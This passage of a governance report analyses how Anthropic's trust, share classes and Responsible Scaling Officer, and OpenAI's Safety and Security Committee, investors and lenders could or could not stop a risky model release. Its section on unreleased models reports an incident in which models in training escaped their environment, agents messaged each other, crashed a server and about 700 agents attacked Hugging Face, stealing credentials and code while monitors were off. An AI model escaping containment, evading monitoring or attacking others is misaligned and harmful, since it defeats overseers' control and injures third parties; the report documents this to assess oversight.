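| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) |
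| Preferred stockholders, who were investors | Yasmin Razavi |

Anthropic intended the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, and did not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions. A trustee can't order the directors to stop a release, but the trustees can replace directors who get such decisions wrong, which may lead directors to choose more carefully.

The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The charter that loops examined suggests that the trust has to work through its directors to prevent such an action. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), went further and described the trust as able to block important decisions. Advance notice alone is still useful, since OpenAI's old board did not reliably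 receive notice even of product launches.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust two powers that don't depend on replacing anyone. The trustees can require Anthropic to get an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it selects. An RSO who thinks the chief executive is wrong could therefore ask the trustees to seek a second opinion. But reviewers get 30 days to comment, and Anthropic doesn't have to hold back the model while they work.

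### Could stockholders override the trust?

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe", because the trust was an experiment and might turn out badly. It did not publish the size of the supermajority or the trust agreement.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If Amazon, Google and a few funds together held enough shares to abolish the trust, the trustees might never dare to use their power.

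The essay also pointed to a clause that lets the company and groups of long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the trust exists for a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules. Somebody else has to have that power, but the clause gives it to the company and its investors, not to members of the public who might think the trustees are too timid.

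To go public, Anthropic had to publish much more. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus on 26 October included the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. TechCrunch's account of the filing, relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), gives the missing voting threshold. Once the founders' control has ended, the trust continues until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board agrees.

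The critics were right that stockholders could abolish the trust, but doing so would be difficult. If every ordinary share counts equally, holders of just over 15% could block abolition. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company, so as long as they kept those shares, they would need only modest support from other stockholders to block it.

Stockholders can't easily use the charter to get around the trust either. In the version of the charter that loops examined, nobody could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust is much better protected than the RSO's power to approve models, which the board can change at its next meeting.

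### The structure after the flotation

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026 and expected trading to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Investors had bought 1.127 billion shares by the time the sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), but they got very little control. In September, Anthropic had asked its existing stockholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

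The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, sets out five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects every director the trust doesn't choose | No |
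| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Their limited voting power protects a cautious RSO from investors who might want to remove the directors after a costly delay, but not from the founders, who include the chief executive.

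The founders' share expires if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days. The founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the company goes public. If a majority of them can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. A serious dispute among the founders over safety could therefore give public investors the deciding votes.

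Employees' shares can give them a vote on one of the trust's four directors, according to 凤凰网's summary of the TechCrunch report. When the trust chooses someone for this "designated" seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. The prospectus cover is consistent with this account. It says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, and that employees can vote on limited matters. Rijo adds that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor.

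Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts a company that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's control therefore lets a senior executive help contest one of the trust's own choices.

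*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders elect three of the seven directors. If employees side with the nominating committee on who fills the designated seat, a fourth director may owe the seat to employees rather than to the trustees, and those four directors would form a majority.

An employee vote could help or harm safety. Many employees understand the models better than the trustees do, and at least 200 of them will have read the full risk report. But employees depend on the company for pay, and many own its stock. OpenAI's staff had similar interests in November 2023, when nearly all of them sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote and could also threaten to leave.

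The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, which can't sell a medicine until regulators approve it, and Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors. The committee is the natural place for the RSO to take a disagreement, but version 3.4 of the policy doesn't mention it or give the RSO a right to report to it. The committee's two members also can't outvote the other five directors on the board.

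### What happens if the officer refuses

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer thinks it is too easy to get past the filters that block questions about biological weapons, and refuses to approve the release. The chief executive thinks the filters are good enough and wants to release the model.

If the chief executive and the RSO must both approve, the release stops for now. The chief executive can improve the filters, order new tests or persuade the RSO, and might also try to appoint a new RSO who approves the release. The policy would not require anyone to tell the board why the first RSO left, although the directors would probably ask, especially if the first RSO was a co-founder.

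The RSO could take the dispute to the board, but there is no formal procedure for doing so. For this example, we assume that the three directors elected by the founders support the chief executive.

| How the trust's directors vote | For the officer | For the chief executive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four support the officer | 4 | 3 | The release stops |
| The designated director supports the chief executive | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
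| One seat is empty and the other three support the officer | 3 | 3 | A tie |

The tie is realistic because one of the trust's seats was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Under the charter that loops examined in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless the vote involved a conflict of interest. A director voting on a model's release would probably not have a conflict in the legal sense, so the chief executive would win 4–3.

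Without a casting vote, a tied board takes no action, so the outcome depends on whether the chief executive or the RSO needs it to act. The release stays blocked if the chief executive needs the board's permission to override the RSO, but it goes ahead if the chief executive has already ordered it and the RSO needs the board to stop it. The lack of a rule on disagreements could therefore determine whether the release happens.

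The trust can change the board's vote count by replacing directors. Suppose the board has voted 4–3 for the release because one trust-elected director supported the chief executive. If that director holds one of the three ordinary trust seats, the trustees can replace the director, and a new vote could go 4–3 against the release. If the director holds the designated seat, the nominating committee can object to the replacement, and employees then decide. If they keep the director, the vote stays 4–3 for the release.

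The trust can therefore be sure of choosing three directors, the same number as the founders, but it can't be sure how they will vote. Directors have to use their own judgment, and a trustee who demanded a promise about a particular model would be asking them to give that up. All four could honestly conclude that the filters were adequate.

Replacing a director also takes time. The trustees have to find a candidate willing to join a divided board, and an employee vote would take longer. A chief executive determined to release the model could do it before then. Anthropic can withdraw a model that customers use through its own service, but it can't undo harm the model has already helped someone cause.

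The marginal risk rule gives the RSO a better chance. The chief executive might concede that the filters are weak but point out that a rival released an equally dangerous model last month. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the trustees can refuse directly, even if all the directors want to go ahead, and the designated seat no longer matters.

A careful chief executive would therefore argue that the filters are adequate rather than rely on competitors. The board could also delete the rule after consulting the trust, but doing so during a dispute would be embarrassing and would give the trustees a good reason to replace directors.

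### Empty seats and a quiet record

The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. An earlier version of the trust was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps joined the board only in May 2024. Hastings followed a year later. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumed that the reason was a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October, so going into the flotation the trust had chosen only three of the six directors in office, although it had the right to choose a majority.

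A seat like this is hard to fill because the person must understand AI, be acceptable to several groups and have no serious conflicts of interest. Still, a company can train and release a new model in five months. The chief executive could break ties, so during each month of delay the trust had less power than its formal rights suggest.

In October 2026, one of the trust's five places was empty, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only original trustee still serving. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs, the newest trustee, had joined just days before the public filing. With four trustees, the trust could split two–two on the kind of question it exists to settle.

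Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The four trustees in October were Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. An RSO with a technical objection might have trouble convincing them without outside help, so the power to request a review could matter more than it first appears.

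The trustees' main job is to choose directors and notice when a company is ignoring bad news, which doesn't require much knowledge of machine learning. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and while it drafted the rule that requires large American banks to have a risk officer. He probably understands better than most alignment researchers how a risk officer can lose an argument inside a company.

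The trust is not publicly known to have ever opposed Anthropic's management. In February 2026, when the company gave up its promise to pause, no trustee publicly objected. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, or management may have dropped plans it expected them to resist. The trustees may also have agreed with management, or gone along with decisions they disliked. Outsiders had the same uncertainty about DeepMind's ethics board, whose members, unlike the trust's, were not public.

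Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust, which gives the trustees a regular chance to speak publicly. If they used the commentary to list the reviews they had requested, the directors they had considered removing and any RSO refusals that management had overruled, outsiders could begin to judge whether the trust supports the officer in practice.

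## OpenAI's committee with power to stop a release, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI gives its in-house risk experts less power than Anthropic gives the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can advise against releasing a model, but the chief executive can decide to release it anyway. A committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can then halt the release. The SSC has stronger outside backing than anyone at Anthropic, because OpenAI has promised California's attorney general to preserve the committee's power, and the attorney general can take OpenAI to court.

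### How OpenAI decides on a release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test the model and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of senior people from across the company. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model can meet the "High" threshold for hacking by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

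If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk would remain. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The SAG can then recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. It has to try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", even though it may need to disrupt a launch.

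The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. That person can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster".

| Who | Who appoints them | What they can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate, for one year at a time | Recommend against it |
| Chief executive or delegate | The company's board | Approve or stop it |
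| Safety and Security Committee | The board of the non-profit that controls the company | Require more safeguards or halt it |

The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is the closest thing OpenAI has to a risk officer. The chair can't block a release, and the chief executive can choose a different chair the following year.

The framework lets the committee review decisions but gives the full board the power to reverse them, so a release goes ahead unless the board intervenes. The committee's own power to halt a release comes from other documents.

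### How the committee got its power

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after a senior safety researcher, Jan Leike, resigned and publicly criticised the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's first members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 the board made the committee independent, and Altman left it, as The Verge reported. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

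A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority. Two years later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, was still asking the company to publish the resolution. At first the committee's veto had the usual weakness of a board resolution.

In December 2024 OpenAI's directors proposed a restructuring that would have left the committee with nothing to oversee. According to Not For Private Gain, the business would have become an ordinary public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, which the committee belonged to, would have been left to do philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

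OpenAI was a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her review lasted over a year, with Moelis & Company as her financial adviser. At the time, the Delaware courts were considering a case about the veto held by Moelis's founder.

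After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the company's equity. It also holds special shares, called Class N, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

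### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, contains the four promises most relevant to the committee. Delaware's statement covers largely the same points.

- The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.
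- The company and the foundation must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

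The first promise is stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy, because the committee can halt a release without showing that the model crossed a threshold or that someone broke a rule. It can do so because it distrusts the tests or worries about a danger that the thresholds don't cover.

The third promise goes beyond the balancing that public benefit status requires. An OpenAI director can't lawfully argue that three months' delay would cost too much. But a director who is thinking about the money can still say the safeguards look adequate, and the real reason would be hard to prove.

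The veto is also fairly hard to remove. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a reduction in its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense.

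The committee's power has two weak points. First, the memorandum requires only "advance notice" of a material change to the committee's authority, with no minimum period. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI promised the committee "will continue to have" its power, but might have to argue this in court. Second, the foundation controls the company only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board can decide to give them up. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the foundation's rights and the committee's contract will survive the offering.

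### A private veto with a public enforcer

OpenAI voluntarily gave the committee its veto in 2024. But the two attorneys general stopped a plan that would have left the non-profit without oversight of the business, and they turned a revocable resolution into a promise to a public authority. They are therefore a large part of why OpenAI has the strongest written release veto at any AI company. The OpenAI Foundation credits their engagement with helping to strengthen its governance.

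Other companies could copy the wording but probably not the enforcement. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI had been a charity for ten years and wanted something from them, whereas Anthropic and Google have never been charities.

An attorney general's role is also very different from a bank supervisor's. Senior people from OpenAI must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, but the office has no examiners inside the company. It protects the charity's purpose and doesn't set standards for models. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but a lawsuit filed after a release could come too late.

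California's SB 53 gives the attorney general a second way to act, but it may not protect the SAG. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with that law and Europe's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Bypassing the SAG, like bypassing Anthropic's officer, might therefore not break state law.

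In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but did not say whether it would investigate.

### Directors who sit on both boards

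For most of the committee's first year under the new structure, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The other directors were responsible both for the company's success and for stopping it when necessary, and those roles could conflict. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

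OpenAI had promised to add a second director who sits only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. In July it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both the foundation's and the company's boards, although each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. It met the deadline in September by appointing Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Christiano joined the committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

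This probably strengthens the committee's technical judgment more than its voting power. Christiano can tell whether a safety test is any good, which part-time directors from other fields might find difficult. But the foundation-only directors are still a minority of the foundation's board, so the directors with two roles could outvote them on who sits on the committee.

### What the committee has delayed

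The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring was announced, the critic Robert Weissman called the non-profit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

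Some evidence for Bartlett's view emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified under oath that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

So the committee has used its power, which sets it apart from DeepMind's ethics board and, as far as outsiders know, Anthropic's trust. Kolter's mention of a final review also suggests that the committee normally looks at models before release. But he didn't say in his testimony which models it delayed, for how long or why. If management never pushed back, the delays may have done the company little harm, or management may have accepted that it would lose. Neither delay is known to have stopped a release that the chief executive was determined to make.

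OpenAI's best-known delays came later, and it presented them as its own decisions. On 7 August 2026 it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest in its framework. It slowed the model's release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's account of these decisions, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), doesn't mention the committee.

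The episode would have been a good occasion for the committee to act. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had expected to write standards for those safeguards before any model reached that level, but it hadn't written them. It announced new safeguards on 18 August, restarted its largest training run ten days later and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising. OpenAI could answer that it did specify safeguards, though only in a blog post. There is no public record of whether the committee asked for written standards first.

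On 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. These decisions are encouraging because they suggest that safety staff can win an argument without a veto. But Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown at the time, so the decisions don't show what would happen if he disagreed with them.

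### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Kolter gave his evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk had helped fund OpenAI as a charity and claimed that its leaders had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. He wanted the court to unwind the for-profit business, remove Altman and Brockman, and make the defendants pay the non-profit up to $150 billion, according to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

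The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so even one of the richest people in the world did not get a ruling on the main question. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal. A donor who sued promptly might still win, but few people could afford to sue.

The memorandum is even harder for a private person to use. Its only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so an employee who learned that the company had ignored the committee would have no obvious way to enforce the memorandum. The employee could tell Bonta's office and hope that it acted.

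Still, the lawsuit got the committee's chair to describe in public how the committee had used its power, which the attorneys general had not done. Private litigation may be more useful for finding out whether a veto works than for enforcing it.

### Models that OpenAI uses but doesn't release

A company can take serious risks with a model before it releases it, and the committee's power over this is less clear.

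| Stage | What the Preparedness Framework requires | Can the committee clearly stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Extra safeguards for models at or near Critical | No |
| Use inside the company | Tests for agents that are a big advance; safeguards against misbehavior if a model with High hacking ability is in large-scale use | No |
| Public release | Safeguards for models at High or above | Yes |

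The memorandum lets the committee oversee safety practices in both "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure it names is halting a release. OpenAI could argue that the committee therefore has no power to stop a training run. The committee could reply that its approval right covers every action relating to safety and security. The contract between the company and the foundation may settle the question, but it isn't public.

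In summer 2026 OpenAI had a serious accident at exactly this stage. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and other reports:

1. In May, models in training found a way out of their closed environment and onto the internet. Agents that were supposed to be isolated also began exchanging messages. A team noticed but did not understand the significance.
2. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
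3. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
4. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.
5. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

The committee could not use its power to stop a release because nobody was proposing one. The important decisions were whether to stop a test and when to restart it, and staff made them within hours or days. A committee of part-time directors could hardly have made each decision, but it could have required in advance that every such test be monitored. OpenAI's monitors did not run on these tests. The committee is now overseeing the investigation, but it is not publicly known whether it had heard about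 the earlier escapes.

OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). These checks are much faster than a committee, but OpenAI's announcements describe no role for the committee in them, and management could presumably relax them.

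Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the report, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That could widen the gap between the companies' internal and public models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

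If OpenAI kept its best models for internal use, customers would be safer from misuse, but the committee's clearest power, stopping a release, would no longer apply to the most dangerous systems. The company would also lose less by holding back a release, because it could still use the model to build the next one.

### The staff the committee depends on

The committee can halt only what it knows about, and most of its information comes from people who work for the chief executive. Neither the memorandum nor the Preparedness Framework requires the committee's consent before OpenAI dismisses its head of safety systems or replaces the chair of the SAG. The Basel principles give a bank's board similar authority over the removal of the bank's risk officer.

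Leike had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company created the committee soon afterwards, but reviewing finished models does little to help a research team get computing power.

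More than two years later, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, made a similar complaint. He had quit by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. That was partly fair, since it had held back a model only days earlier. But OpenAI was defending its decisions rather than the culture Robinson had criticised, in which staff prepare the evidence for those decisions.

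Other senior people left in 2026, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026; Not For Private Gain). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

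These departures make the committee's work harder, because a new head of safety takes time to learn which test results to distrust. They don't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for caution. The attorney general could ask about them at the quarterly meetings, but OpenAI has no specific duty to explain them.

The foundation could solve part of this problem by hiring its own experts or borrowing the company's. The company must provide staff and access to its models free of charge when the foundation reasonably needs them, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although the foundation had hired several people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of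 OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

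## Conditions set by investors and insurers, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI agreed to protect its safety committee's veto because it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. It was also in a hurry, because SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had made restructuring by about the end of 2025 a condition of up to $20 billion in new funding. An investor who can get a company to restructure could perhaps also get it to wait for its risk officer's approval. An insurer could try something similar by refusing to cover any model the officer hadn't approved.

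### A loan that needs the officer's signature

Companies that borrow large sums usually have to send their lender regular certificates, signed by a senior finance executive, confirming that they are keeping to the loan's conditions. A lender to an AI company could ask for a certificate from the risk officer too. The clause might read:

> Before releasing any model more capable than its last, the borrower will send the lender a certificate signed by its risk officer. If it releases the model without one, interest on the loan rises from 9% to 13% until the officer signs or the borrower withdraws the model. The borrower may not replace the officer without the lender's consent.

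The two interest rates come from a real contract. Rijo reports that chip supplier Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) from Anthropic instead of rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Rijo mentions no safety condition, but lenders can evidently charge more when a borrower breaks a promise. The clause's last sentence stops the borrower from simply changing officers.

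A higher interest rate probably wouldn't stop management from releasing a profitable model over the officer's refusal. On a $10 billion loan, four extra percentage points cost $400 million a year, or about $33 million a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures. If the new model raised revenue by even 1%, the extra $56 million a month would exceed the extra interest.

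The lender could instead demand the whole $10 billion back. That would worry any chief executive, but the lender might not want to.

| Who holds the clause | What they can do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Charge more interest | Nothing, and they earn more |
| Lender | Demand immediate repayment | They may damage a good customer and recover less than they lent |
| Investor paying in stages | Withhold the next payment | They give up shares that may have risen in value |
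| Insurer | Cancel the policy | They lose a customer |
| Insurer | Refuse to pay a claim | Little, and they save the money |

Investors and insurers will most readily use the sanctions that cost them least, which are charging more interest and refusing claims. But an insurer refuses a claim only after the harm has happened. The threat of refusal would still help if the company feared it beforehand.

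A lender can also waive a breach, often in return for a fee, so the officer's refusal might earn the lender money without delaying the model. The officer isn't a party to the loan and couldn't prevent this. A better clause would let the lender waive a breach only with the consent of a body that has no money at stake, such as Anthropic's trust.

### What investors have actually asked for

SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a two-stage investment in which SoftBank and its partners would put in $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December. If OpenAI had not completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early 2026, the second payment would be only $10 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could have looked for other investors to make up the difference.

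The "waterfall" was the set of rules on who received OpenAI's profits, in what order and up to what limit. Since 2019 OpenAI had capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest backers, and any profits above the cap were to go to the non-profit. The restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares, so the best-known condition an investor has placed on an AI company's funding helped remove a limit on investors' profits.

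The condition worked. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank invested another $22.5 billion on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The deadline may also have helped the attorneys general by making it harder for OpenAI to delay until they lost interest.

Enforcing the deadline would also have cost SoftBank, which had agreed to buy at a valuation of $260 billion before the new investment. By October 2025, OpenAI's employees were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion. SoftBank would have found it hard to explain to its own shareholders why it had given up part of a purchase at roughly half price over a missed deadline, and perhaps even harder to explain giving it up over a risk officer's worries.

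Anthropic's largest backers have also promised money in stages:

| Investor | Paid first | Paid later | Condition for the later money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and partners, in OpenAI | $10 billion | Up to $30 billion | Restructuring, or the payment falls to $10 billion |
| Google, in Anthropic | $10 billion | $30 billion | Performance targets, including revenue |
| Amazon, in Anthropic | $5 billion | $20 billion | "Certain commercial milestones" |

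Both Anthropic deals date from April 2026. The Google figures come from Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) and the Amazon figures from ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*. Rijo adds that when Anthropic published the contracts, it blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's money and the units of computing capacity tied to Amazon's.

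A revenue target makes a risk officer's job harder. If the officer holds back a model for three months, the company loses sales and may wait longer for its next instalment of funding. Any delay makes a sales target harder to meet, whatever the reason for it, so the target can have this effect even if Google and Amazon did not intend it.

None of these published terms ties money to a safety decision. The blacked-out passages seem unlikely to contain such a condition, because a company may withhold only contract details that are not material to investors. A lender's power to penalise the release of a new model would be difficult to call immaterial. OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish its contracts, so less is known about its terms.

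The closest thing to a capability condition is in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people). OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, so Microsoft could have lost valuable rights because of its partner's judgment. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The clause was about dividing the profits from AGI, not about safety, but Microsoft wanted someone other than OpenAI to check a judgment about a model when a lot of money depended on it.

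### The price of waiting

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The first trades, at $111.50, briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation, a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion on paper.

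Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

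Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Its obligations for the coming year average $17.7 billion a quarter, so revenue has to keep growing just to cover them. About $8 billion of those obligations falls due in six weeks, the length of the training delay that Anthropic announced in November. Most of that money isn't wasted, because the computers can still serve existing customers, but a chief executive could present the figure to the board.

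Anthropic could nevertheless afford a three-month delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale and describes the company as profitable. Dario Amodei has said that it plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. The more serious commercial fear is that customers would move to a rival and stay there.

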